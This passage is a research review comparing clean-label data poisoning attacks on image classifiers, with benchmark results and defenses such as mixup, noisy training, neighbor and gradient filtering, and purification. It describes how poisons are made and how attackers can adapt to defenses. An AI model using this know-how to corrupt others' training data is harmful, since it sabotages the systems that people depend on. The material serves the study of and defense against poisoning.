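These later attacks refine gradient matching, which is still in use. *SAGE* includes it among three representative clean-label attacks. Gradient matching and its refinements all avoid the full two-level problem. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tackles that problem directly by calculating how the outcome of a complete training run depends on the training data. Its test used a 12-epoch CIFAR-10 run that normally reaches 92.4% accuracy. Corrupting 1,000 of 40,000 training examples (2.5%) reduced accuracy to 78%, whereas the strongest earlier attack of that type reduced it by less than one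 point.

That attack aimed to lower accuracy on all images and changed labels as well as pixels, so the 2.5% isn't comparable with the budgets above. It also required changing the training procedure so that the outcome would vary smoothly with the data, which a clean-label attacker can't do because they have no control over how the victim trains.

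## The unified benchmark: the same attacks under common conditions

The papers on feature collision and convex polytope used different networks, amounts of training data and limits on the poisons, so their success rates don't show which attack is stronger. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting and changed one condition at a time to find out what its success depended on. They then ran all the attacks through a fixed set of tests, which other researchers have since used to evaluate newer attacks and defenses.

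The first version of Schwarzschild and colleagues' paper, from 2020, covered feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoor attacks. They concluded that many of these posed no practical threat, and that none had a significant effect on networks trained from scratch. They later added bullseye polytope and gradient matching. In the milder abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, they write that existing methods "may not generalize to realistic settings".

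### Reproducing the original attacks

For feature collision, Schwarzschild and colleagues made 50 poisons with a 30% watermark and no hard limit on pixel changes. The victim was the same small AlexNet the attacker had used, pretrained on CIFAR-10, and it trained all its layers for another 20 epochs on the same data plus the poisons. For convex polytope, they made five poisons with pixel changes limited to 25.5, and the victim trained a new last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each trial used one of ten separately trained networks and a random target, poison class and set of base images. Over 100 trials, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%.

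Both rates are well above the original ones. With 50 poisons, Shafahi and colleagues succeeded against 53% of random airplanes and about 60% of birds. They fine-tuned for ten epochs instead of 20, which may explain some of the difference. The learning rate in the reproduction is also unclear, because Schwarzschild and colleagues give it as 0.001 × 0.5⁶, which is about 0.000016, but print the result as 0.00015625, ten times higher.

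The reproduction also made the convex polytope attack much easier than in the original test by giving the attacker the victim's own feature extractor. Zhu and colleagues had made their poisons on 18 surrogate networks and attacked networks whose weights they didn't know, succeeding about half the time. The drops from 92% and 88% therefore measure how sensitive the reproduced attacks are to each condition, not how far the original papers overstated their results.

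Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the original papers had picked easy pairs of classes. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time with airplane targets and frog poisons, and convex polytope succeeded 83% of the time with frog targets and ship poisons. Both attacks did better on random pairs, so the original choices don't seem to have favored them. For convex polytope, the 5-point difference from random pairs could easily be due to chance.

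### One change at a time

The main changes were to the victim's network or the limit on the poisons, apart from one test that flipped the target image. The number of poisons stayed at 50 for feature collision and five for convex polytope.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced original setting | 92% | 88% |
| Pretraining with augmentation and Adam | 42% | 37% |
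| Pretraining with augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% |
| Black-box victim | 4% | 16% |

Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are algorithms for updating a network's weights. Adam adapts the step size to each weight, while SGD uses one step size for all of them. Both original papers used Adam, but SGD with momentum had become the usual choice for networks of this kind.

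Schwarzschild and colleagues added the random crops and flips to the victim's pretraining, so these two rows show how the attacks do against a better-trained network, not whether a poison survives cropping. Augmentation raised AlexNet's test accuracy from 74% to 82% with Adam and to 86% with SGD, and ResNet-18's from 87% to 95%. Networks that generalize better may have fewer of the flaws that the poisons exploit. The feature collision test also added normalization, which rescales each image's color values and was already part of the convex polytope setting.

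They write that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. The results support this for the convex polytope attack, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD. Feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD, at 51% compared with 42%, but that difference has a standard error of about 7 points and could be chance.

For convex polytope with augmentation and SGD, the paper gives 19.09% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. An experiment with 100 trials can't produce 19.09%, but 21 successes in 110 trials would. The appendix figure fits the stated method better, and both figures are far below 88%.

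Feature collision almost never worked on ResNet-18. The attacker apparently had access to the victim's network in this test, since Schwarzschild and colleagues report mismatched architectures separately. Shafahi and colleagues thought their watermarked attack worked because their AlexNet was too limited to separate the target from all the poisons. ResNet-18 is much more capable, so the failure fits their view.

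The limit on pixel changes affected the two attacks very differently. A bound of 8 removes nearly all of the watermark that feature collision needs against fine-tuning, but convex polytope used no watermark. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that the bound significantly weakened every attack, but convex polytope's drop from 88% to 80% has a standard error of about 5 points and could be due to chance.

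The convex polytope attack succeeded more often when the victim's feature extractor had pretrained on different data from the fine-tuning set. In the original setting, the victim fine-tuned on images that its extractor had already trained on. When the extractor had trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain why. An extractor trained on CIFAR-10 may group each class into a tight cluster, with the target well inside its own. One that hasn't trained on these classes may separate them less cleanly, which would make the target more vulnerable to the attack.

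Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 16% in this test, which also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18. Schwarzschild and colleagues still say the attack did better with separate pretraining data, and 16% is higher than the 4% it achieved on a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10. The row in the table therefore combines the effect of the new network, which hurt the attack, with that of the separate pretraining data, which probably helped it.

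The black-box result for feature collision has a similar problem. The attacker made poisons on AlexNet and the victim used ResNet-18, but the attack had already failed on ResNet-18, so its 4% success rate doesn't isolate the effect of an unknown architecture. The convex polytope result is more informative. Success fell from 88% to 16% when the poisons came from ResNet-18 and the victim was MobileNet-V2. However, this test used only one surrogate, and Zhu and colleagues had designed convex polytope to use many against unfamiliar networks.

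### The standardized tests

The benchmark uses random CIFAR-10 test images as targets and makes the poisons from training images. Every poison must stay within a bound of 8. Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed 100 combinations of target, poison class and base images in advance and used them for every attack, so an attack can't score higher just because it drew easier targets.

In the transfer-learning test, the victim freezes a feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class. The attacker may alter 25 of them, which is 1% of the training set and 10% of the poison class. The attacker receives a ResNet-18 extractor, and the victim uses the same one in the white-box test. In the black-box test, the victims use VGG11 and MobileNet-V2, and the score is the average of the two.

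The from-scratch test uses all 50,000 training images, including 500 poisons. For each set of poisons, a ResNet-18, a MobileNet-V2 and a VGG11 each train for 200 epochs with data augmentation. The published scores come from poisons made on ResNet-18, so the ResNet-18 result is grey-box and the other two are black-box. The overall score averages all three, so it mixes results for attackers who know the victim's architecture with results for attackers who don't.

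To get a new attack onto the public leaderboard, researchers must also post their poisoned datasets so that others can check the results. The project page that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain lists these scores for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Frozen, white-box | Frozen, black-box | Scratch, ResNet-18 | Scratch, MobileNet-V2 | Scratch, VGG11 | Scratch, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
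| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |

The transfer-learning scores for feature collision and convex polytope are uncertain because the paper reports two different sets. The scores in its main results match the project page. Those in the appendix's complete results are lower and match the 2020 version, with feature collision at 16% in the white-box test and 3.5% in the black-box test, and convex polytope at 24% and 4.5%. The higher scores are probably the later ones, because a separate appendix experiment with the same setup and 25 poisons gives white-box rates of 22% for feature collision and 33% for convex polytope. Bullseye polytope scores far above both attacks in either set.

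Some of the lowest scores may not reflect poisoning. After transfer learning, VGG11 and MobileNet-V2 classify about 77% of test images correctly, on average. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would assign about 2.5% of random targets to the poison class without any attack. This rate is below 1% for a ResNet-18 or MobileNet-V2 trained from scratch. A black-box score of 3.5% is therefore barely distinguishable from no effect. Gradient matching's 25% on MobileNet-V2 is clearly higher than chance would produce.

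### Frozen extractors

Convex polytope's white-box score is surprisingly low. The attack can't fail when the target lies inside the polytope and the last layer fits all the poisons. ResNet-18 models that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained this way on clean data fit 99.98% of their training images, so in most of the failed attacks the target was probably outside the polytope during the victim's training.

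The smaller perturbation bound may have kept the poisons from surrounding the target, or the victim's crops and flips may have shifted the poisons' features. Neither the bound nor pretraining on CIFAR-100 hurt convex polytope much when Schwarzschild and colleagues tested them separately. Bullseye polytope should tolerate feature shifts better, which would fit its score of 85%. In Aghakhani and colleagues' own comparison, which used five poisons and a larger bound, bullseye polytope's lead over convex polytope was much smaller.

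With only one surrogate, however, centering the target did little for transfer to other architectures, and bullseye polytope's success rate dropped to 8.5% in the black-box test. The 2020 version of the benchmark also included a grey-box test, in which the attacker knew the victim was a ResNet-18 but the victim's weights differed from the surrogate's. Compared with that version's white-box test, the change in weights cut feature collision's success rate from 16% to 7% and convex polytope's from 24% to 7%.

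The 2020 version also tested fine-tuning every layer, again with 25 poisons among 2,500 images. White-box success was 4% for feature collision and 17% for convex polytope. Feature collision clearly did worse than it had with a frozen extractor, but convex polytope's drop from 24% with a frozen extractor could be chance.

### Training from scratch

Feature collision and the two polytope attacks almost never worked when the victim trained from scratch. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this setting is much harder for attacks designed for transfer learning, including their own bullseye polytope. Gradient matching did far better with the same number of poisons, so these failures don't show that training from scratch is safe.

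Gradient matching's lower scores on other architectures depend partly on which surrogates the attacker uses. In Geiping and colleagues' own results on this benchmark, poisons made with one ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Six surrogates, two of each architecture, raised these rates to 49%, 38% and 35%, and the average from 30% to 41%, with the same number of poisons. Four surrogates of the same architecture averaged only 33%, with no improvement on VGG11, so the variety of surrogates mattered more than their number. The attacker in the six-surrogate test had to know which architectures to include.

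Geiping and colleagues' result for MobileNet-V2 is 11 points higher than the benchmark's 25%, although their other two results for a single surrogate match the benchmark's. The 11-point difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

MetaPoison, the other main attack designed for training from scratch, has no score on the benchmark. Each set of poisons takes about six hours to make, so the 100 sets would take one graphics card about 600 hours, not counting the time to train the victim models.

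### TinyImageNet

Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran the attacks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. With a frozen feature extractor and white-box access, bullseye polytope succeeded 100% of the time, feature collision 49% and convex polytope 14%. Convex polytope had succeeded more often than feature collision in the equivalent CIFAR-10 test, so the ranking of these two attacks depends on the dataset.

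The black-box success rates were 10.5% for bullseye polytope and 1% for convex polytope. The rate for feature collision is 2% in the paper but 32% on the project page. The 32% is probably a misprint, because the paper's figure has a standard error of 5 points, which Schwarzschild and colleagues use when an attack succeeds fewer than five times in 100 trials. A 32% success rate would have a standard error of 4.7 points.

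Bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time against a network trained from scratch, gradient matching 32%, and feature collision 4%. Convex polytope never succeeded. Aghakhani and colleagues note that bullseye polytope, their attack, had the highest score in this test after succeeding less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the printed standard errors imply only 25 trials per attack, so the top two attacks had 11 and 8 successes. The 12-point lead has a standard error of nearly 14 points, so this test doesn't establish which of the two is better.

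The 44% is still far too high to be ordinary misclassification, and it contradicts any general claim that attacks on fixed features can't work when the victim is trained from scratch. It is unclear why the result differs from the one on CIFAR-10, because the images, the number of classes and the victim's architecture all changed. The victim is VGG16 in the paper but VGG11 on the project page. VGG16 is more likely to be right, because the paper also gives training details and an accuracy of 59% for a VGG16 on all the TinyImageNet classes.

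### Attacks outside their intended conditions

Common rules make scores comparable, but they can remove parts of an attack that its designers relied on. The bound of 8 rules out feature collision's watermark and replaces its penalty on large changes with a hard limit. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a paper about a defense, reports a test that kept the penalty instead. Feature collision then succeeded in 8 of the first 20 benchmark setups (40%), compared with the official 22%, although 20 trials are too few to be sure that the difference is real. The same paper reports 86 successes in 100 setups for bullseye polytope, close to the benchmark's 85%, although it describes a larger training set.

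The benchmark also covers a narrow range of victims. Its CIFAR-10 scores come from three convolutional architectures, the type that dominated image classification at the time, and it includes no vision transformers. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the number of networks small so that laboratories with modest computing resources could take part, since each attack needs 100 trials and each trial requires training at least one victim.

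An average over random targets also doesn't show how much success varies between images. An attack that always works on a quarter of images and never on the rest would score the same as one with a 25% chance on every image, but the two pose different threats to the owner of a particular system. Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should focus on the images hardest to poison.

### How success grows with the budget

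The main benchmark fixes the number of poisons for each task, so its scores don't show how many more a weak attack would need. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this more directly in an additional experiment. They kept the training set at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisons to 50 (2% of the training set), 100 (4%) and 250 (10%). They froze the feature extractor and again used a perturbation bound of 8.

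| Attack | Victim | 50 poisons | 100 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | White-box | 23% | 59% | 93% |
| Feature collision | Black-box | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Feature collision, several surrogates | White-box | 17% | 40% | 79% |
| Feature collision, several surrogates | Black-box | 19.5% | 33% | 69% |
| Convex polytope | White-box | 24% | 38% | 49% |
| Convex polytope | Black-box | 8% | 2.5% | 5% |
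| Convex polytope, several surrogates | White-box | 22% | 33% | 47% |
| Convex polytope, several surrogates | Black-box | 22% | 28% | 37% |

In the white-box test, where the attacker has the victim's feature extractor, feature collision's success rate rose from 23% with 50 poisons to 93% with 250. This is an exception to Schwarzschild and colleagues' description of the gains from larger budgets as almost always small. In this setting, an attack that looks weak at the official budget of 25 poisons becomes reliable with ten times as many.

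Without that extractor, adding more poisons made on a single surrogate helped very little, and even with 250 the attack succeeded only 17% of the time. Making the poisons on several architectures raised this to 69% but lowered white-box success somewhat, because each poison then had to work on several networks within the same bound. If the victims used some of those architectures, this test was closer to grey-box than black-box.

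If success rises linearly between the budgets in the table, feature collision reaches 50% at about 90 poisons in the white-box test. Against an unfamiliar network, the version with several surrogates reaches 50% at about 170. The attacker therefore needs roughly twice as many poisons, as well as several networks to make them on. With one surrogate, success doesn't come close to 50% at any tested budget, so we know only that the attacker would need more than 250 poisons.

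These estimates depend on a few data points, and the ones at 250 poisons are less certain than they look. The standard errors imply that each black-box rate at the two smaller budgets comes from 200 tests, 100 on each of the two victim architectures, but that the 17% and 69% rates at 250 poisons come from only 100 tests each. If those tests used just one of the architectures, some of the rise between 100 and 250 poisons could be due to the change in the architectures tested.

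Each class has only 250 training images, so at the largest budget the attacker alters every example of the poison class and the victim has no clean ones to learn from. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 25 poisoned images for the main test partly because they considered even that, a tenth of a class, a large budget in practice.

Convex polytope gained much less from extra poisons. It was ahead of feature collision with 25 poisons but well behind with 100. A few well-placed poisons may be enough to satisfy convex polytope's objective, leaving the rest to contribute nothing, whereas feature collision moves every poison towards the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't include bullseye polytope or gradient matching in this experiment, so there is no comparable measure of how many poisons the two highest-scoring attacks need.

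## Data augmentation and other changes to training

The benchmark's victims randomly cropped and flipped their training images, which gradient matching accounts for when it makes the poisons. A victim can also alter the images more drastically, add noise during training, or discard images that look suspicious. Researchers have tested all of these changes, but nearly always with a fixed number of poisoned images.

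### Mixing and cutting images

Mixup blends two training images and their labels. It draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and trains the network on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\, y_j$$

With a mixing weight $\lambda$ of 0.7, blending a frog with a truck gives an image that is 70% frog and 30% truck, and the label is split in the same proportions. If the frog is a poison with perturbation $\Delta_i$, the blend contains only $\lambda\Delta_i$, so a pixel change of 16 shrinks to about 11 and is overlaid on a faint truck. The partner image and $\lambda$ also change each time the network trains on the frog. Blending four images instead of two shrinks a change of 16 to 4 on average.

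CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label between the two images' classes in proportion to area. Any part of a poisoned image that stays visible keeps its perturbation at full strength, and the rest of the perturbation is lost. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle and keeps the label. MaxUp makes several random versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

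All of these disturb the exact pixel pattern that steers the poison's gradient. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) suggest a second reason mixup might help. A successful attack often leaves the target in a small pocket of the poison class, surrounded by images with other labels. Mixup trains the network to change its output gradually between images, which makes such pockets harder to maintain.

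### Gradient matching against stronger augmentation

Borgnia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set) and a bound of 16. They averaged results over 20 runs, each with a random target and poison class. The basic attacker did not expect the victim to use augmentation. The adaptive attacker knew about the augmentation and applied it when training the surrogate.

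| Victim's augmentation | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Mixup halved the basic attack's success rate and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, a good tradeoff when the attacker doesn't expect it. Against the adaptive attack, the three augmentations that barely reduced accuracy left success rates of 60–81%. Four-way mixup lost most of its effect. MaxUp kept the rate down to 20% but lowered accuracy by 6 points, so the claim in the paper's title doesn't apply to its strongest defense.

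With 20 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. CutMix's apparent improvement against the adaptive attack, from 75% to 60%, could easily be chance, and so could its 12-point advantage over mixup. Borgnia and colleagues attribute that advantage to the fact that mixup leaves the whole perturbation in the picture, while an attacker can't know in advance which part CutMix will remove. The explanation is plausible, but these data are too few to support it. It is also unclear how many networks some of the figures are based on, because 20 single trials can't produce a rate of 72%.

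The adaptive column is best read as a minimum, because the attacker could probably have done better. Borgnia and colleagues changed only how the surrogate trained. They don't describe blending or cutting the poisons while optimizing them. Gradient matching applies crops and flips to the poisons at that stage so that they survive those changes in training. An attacker could sample random partners and blending weights in the same way, although the attack would then have to handle a much wider range of images.

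Borgnia and colleagues kept the budget at 1% throughout, so the tests don't show whether 1,000 or 2,000 poisons would overcome mixup.

### Adding noise to the gradients

Researchers developed differentially private training to stop a network from revealing individual training examples. At every step, it limits the length of the gradients and adds random noise to them, so a few unusual images have less influence on the weights. This should weaken a poison, but it also reduces the influence of rare, useful clean images.

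Borgnia and colleagues tested this defense under the same conditions as their augmentations. A noise level of 0.01 lowered accuracy by less than one point, and the basic attack still succeeded 77% of the time. Five times as much noise cut the success rate to 1%, but accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.6%. The attacker can prepare for this defense as well, by limiting the size of the poisons' gradient and adding fresh noise to it each time they compare it with the target's gradient. This raised the success rate from 1% to 40%, while the victim still lost just as much accuracy.

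Geiping and colleagues had introduced this countermeasure and called it naive. They found that pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the victim model's accuracy by more than 20 points. Their version limits the gradient of the whole batch rather than of each image, so the limit alone doesn't stop one poisoned image from dominating its batch. They relied on earlier work that had identified the noise as the part of the defense that matters.

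Training for longer recovers some of the accuracy lost to noisy training. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, noisy training limited gradient matching to a 2% success rate with 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 8. Accuracy was 70% after 40 epochs and 81% after 200, compared with 92% and 95% for undefended networks. None of these studies raised the number of poisons against a network trained with noise.

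### Removing images that disagree with their neighbors

Feature collision and the polytope attacks place poisons near the target in feature space, usually among images of the target's class. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this to filter out poisons. It discards every training image whose label differs from the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbors.

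Suppose five poisoned ships surround a frog. With $k = 50$, each poison has at most four other poisons among its neighbors, and most of the rest are frogs, so the filter discards it. In general, $n$ poisons can't form a majority if $k$ is more than $2n$. The defender doesn't know $n$, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of images in a class. At the lower end, an attacker would need a cluster of poisons more than half the size of a class to outvote the frogs. On CIFAR-10, that is over 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. This is a rough estimate, since nearby clean images of the poison class could supply some of the votes.

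The filter worked almost perfectly in the settings for which Peri and colleagues designed it. They tested it on 16 sets of 50 watermarked feature-collision poisons, and each set had fooled an undefended victim. The filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and no attack succeeded afterwards. Against convex polytope, it removed all 510 poisons in 102 sets of five. It also removed 4.3% of the clean images, but accuracy stayed at about 94%.

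As a control, they deleted a random 10% of the images, which stopped a third of the convex polytope attacks. A random deletion of that size removes at least one of five poisons about 41% of the time, so some of these attacks may have failed because one poison was missing. The same control stopped only 12.5% of the attacks that used 50 poisons.

In both tests, the victim began with a feature extractor trained on clean data. A victim who trains from scratch has to get features from a network that has already trained on the poisons, and gradient matching doesn't need its poisons to be near the target. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that Deep k-NN reduced gradient matching's success rate only from 25% to 21% over 100 sets of 500 poisons, a difference that could be due to chance. The defense also lengthened a 40-epoch run from 15 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

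Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were spread through feature space much like clean images. They tested another kind of outlier filter on 2,000 poisons, a 4% budget. When the filter discarded 500 images, 248 of them were poisons, compared with 200 for random deletion. They measured only how many poisons the filter caught, so the test at this larger budget doesn't show what happens to the attack's success.

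Only Aghakhani and colleagues have directly tested a larger poison budget against neighbor filtering. In their test of bullseye polytope, going from five poisons to ten restored much of the attack's success. But their filter used only $k = 8$ neighbors, and the rule above would require more than 20 against ten poisons. Some of the recovery may therefore be due to the small $k$, which a careful defender could increase.

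### Dropping isolated images during training

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* introduces EPIC, which looks for unusual gradients instead of unusual features. A poison that successfully imitates the target's gradient moves away from the other images in its class. Because each poison starts from a different picture, it doesn't join the other poisons either, and ends up isolated. The defense works as follows:

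1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images whose gradients together cover the class well. In the mildest setting, these make up 10% of the data.
3. Assign every image to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop any representative to which no other image belongs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

To save time, the defense compares only the gradients at the input to the last layer, which capture most of the variation.

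With 500 poisons, a perturbation bound of 8 and 200 epochs of training, EPIC's mildest setting cut gradient matching's success from 45% to 2.3% and lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. The strictest setting cut success to 0.7% but lowered accuracy by almost 8 points. At a bound of 16 with 40 epochs, success fell from 90% to 10% in the mildest setting and to zero in the next one, each measured over 20 sets of poisons. Against bullseye polytope with a frozen extractor, EPIC cut success from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy.

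The same work tried different combinations of the 500 poisons to find the smallest set that still fooled the network. Gradient matching against a network trained from scratch needed about 8% of them, or 40 images, while bullseye polytope with a frozen extractor needed around 90%. So the number of poisons inserted in an attack on training from scratch may greatly overstate the number that matter, but an attacker can't leave out the other 460 without knowing beforehand which ones will work.

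In these experiments, undefended success on the same 100 poisoned datasets rose from 25% after 40 epochs to 45% after 200. A defense that seems sufficient in a short training run may therefore be facing a weaker attack than it would in a long one. However, He and colleagues found, at a different bound, that longer training slightly weakens gradient matching.

An attacker who knows about EPIC would want poisons with similar gradients, so that none is isolated. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* suggests that choosing the base images carefully might achieve this, but reports no such attack. A larger budget might also help by giving each poison more potential neighbors, but the tests varied the perturbation bound and kept the budget at 1%.

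### Adding noise to the images, or rebuilding them

The same three researchers later proposed a defense that keeps every image but adds noise to it. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, begin with five epochs of ordinary training with random noise. For each image $x_i$, they then look for a large change $\epsilon_i$ that barely affects the network's output:

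$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \leq 16} \; D_{KL}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big) - c\,\|\epsilon\|_2$$

Here $f$ gives the network's class probabilities, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much they shift. The second term, with weight $c$, rewards larger noise. The victim adds this fixed "friendly" noise to the image, plus new random noise each time the network trains on it. The idea is that a poison works only at a precise point in pixel space, so a small shift in a harmless direction should disrupt its gradient.

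With 500 poisons, a bound of 16 and 80 epochs of training, this reduced gradient matching's success from 75% to zero over 20 sets of poisons and lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. In the same comparison, Deep k-NN left success at 75%, while the mildest version of EPIC also reduced it to zero, with an accuracy of 90.0%.

It isn't clear that the friendly noise is necessary. When Liu and colleagues used only random noise, drawn uniformly between -32 and 32, attack success was also zero and accuracy was 91.6%. Two other kinds of random noise, Gaussian and one that shifts every value by exactly 32, lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Friendly noise alone left attack success at 10%. With only 20 trials, one success changes the success rate by 5 points, so the test can't separate the best versions.

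The defense did much worse with a frozen feature extractor. Attack success fell from 100% to 35% for bullseye polytope and to 30% for feature collision, while accuracy dropped from 92% to 79%. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 45% to 20% with the defense. However, the defended models in that test also used crops and flips while the undefended ones didn't, so the noise may not explain the whole drop.

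An attacker could prepare for the random noise by sampling it, just as gradient matching samples crops and flips. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't prepare because an image with $p$ pixels has at least $2^p$ possible noise patterns, but the attacker doesn't have to try them all. They tested this kind of preparation with Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack built on gradient matching. Its success rate against the defense rose from 22% to about 31%, with standard errors of 8 or 9 points, so the preparation may have helped a little or not at all. They don't report the equivalent test for an attack on a single unaltered target. They also assert that an attacker can break filters by adding more poisons, but their experiments keep the poison budget at 1%.

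Purification goes further and replaces each training image with a reconstruction. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a network that encodes an image using a limited set of learned codes and then rebuilds it. A faint perturbation has no code of its own, so the reconstruction should leave it out. After purification, the reported attack success rates are 0–1.64%, and classifier accuracy is between 91% and 95%. These rates don't measure how many more poisoned images would be needed for an attack to succeed.

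### Retesting the filters with 500 poisons

*SAGE* (2026) tests several filters against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. It also proposes a new filter for a defender who has already found some of the poisoned images. The defender starts with 22 inspected CIFAR-10 images: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. The filter uses a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 to compare every other training image with these 22, and removes those that are more similar to the poisons than to the clean images.

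Each attack used 500 poisons at bounds of 8, 16 and 22, with 20 targets. The new filter caught at least 480 of the 500 on average and reduced success to zero for the two feature-space attacks and to at most 5% for gradient matching. The results for gradient matching at a bound of 16 were:

| Filter | Success | Accuracy | Images removed | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
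| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |

(Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean.)

Filtering may not fully explain why Deep k-NN appears to be a strong defense here, when it had almost no effect on gradient matching in the two earlier comparisons. Deep k-NN removed 225 of 50,000 images, less than 0.5%, yet accuracy fell by nearly 5 points, more than losing so few images should cause. The networks trained after filtering probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way, which may have lowered both their accuracy and the attack's success. The same doubt applies to every filter in the table, including SAGE.

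EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but only 12% of the poisons (60 images), fewer than random deletion would have removed. It could still have stopped the attack if those 60 included the 40 or so that mattered, but *SAGE* doesn't check this.

With a frozen extractor, accuracy changed much less, so the comparison is more trustworthy. At a bound of 8, bullseye polytope succeeded against all 20 targets without a defense. SAGE removed all 500 poisons and stopped every attack. Deep k-NN removed only 65 on average, but success still fell to 20%. This fits the finding that bullseye polytope needs about 90% of its poisons in this setting. An attacker might compensate by using moderately more poisons, but all the CIFAR-10 tests used 500.

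On TinyImageNet, the new filter caught only 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. *SAGE* suggests that the attack needs a large enough share of its poisons to survive. However, the drop could be chance, since it was from six successes in 20 trials to two.

The new filter also depends on the two confirmed poisons resembling the rest. An attacker could make the poisons less alike, though each one would then be somewhat weaker. *SAGE* calls this the most fundamental attack on the method and leaves testing it to future work.

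## How success depends on the target image

In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much success varies between targets by running gradient matching against the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set. They attacked each airplane once for each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attacks, and poisoned 1% of the training set each time. For each attack, they trained eight ResNet-18 networks from different random weights and counted how many classified the airplane as the poison class.

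The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but 58.67% of them succeeded on all eight networks, while 17.44% succeeded on three at most. Chance alone wouldn't produce this spread. If every attack had the same 79% chance on every network, only about 15% would succeed on all eight, and about 1% would succeed on three or fewer. Most of the variation must come from the target and the poison class. Success on all eight networks still doesn't prove that an attack always works, since an attack with a true success rate of 70% would succeed on all eight about 6% of the time.

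### Ergodic prediction accuracy

Xu and colleagues expected that images that are easy to classify would be hard to poison. In a linear classifier, a target far from the decision boundary keeps its label unless the boundary moves a long way. Distance to the boundary is less informative for a deep network, because training changes the features too. The researchers instead looked at how early and how consistently a network classifies the target correctly during training on clean data.

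Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions for the target over all the epochs of several clean training runs:

$$\mathrm{EPA} = \frac{1}{RK}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{r,k}$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs and $K$ is the number of epochs in each. The term $c_{r,k}$ is 1 if the network classifies the target correctly after epoch $k$ of run $r$, and 0 if it doesn't.

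If two networks are each trained for five epochs, each image gets 10 predictions. Suppose both networks get one airplane wrong after the first epoch and right after the other four. Its EPA is 0.8, because 8 of the 10 predictions are correct. On a second airplane, both networks keep changing their answer, and each is right after three of the five epochs, including the last, so its EPA is 0.6. Final accuracy is the same for both airplanes, because both end up with the right label.

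Xu and colleagues calculated each target's EPA from 4,000 predictions, one per epoch over 100 training runs of 40 epochs. Training 100 networks takes a lot of compute, but the same networks can be used to calculate the EPA of every test image without running an attack. Across the nine poison classes, gradient matching succeeded 22% of the time for a car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% for one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% for one with an EPA of 0.0275.

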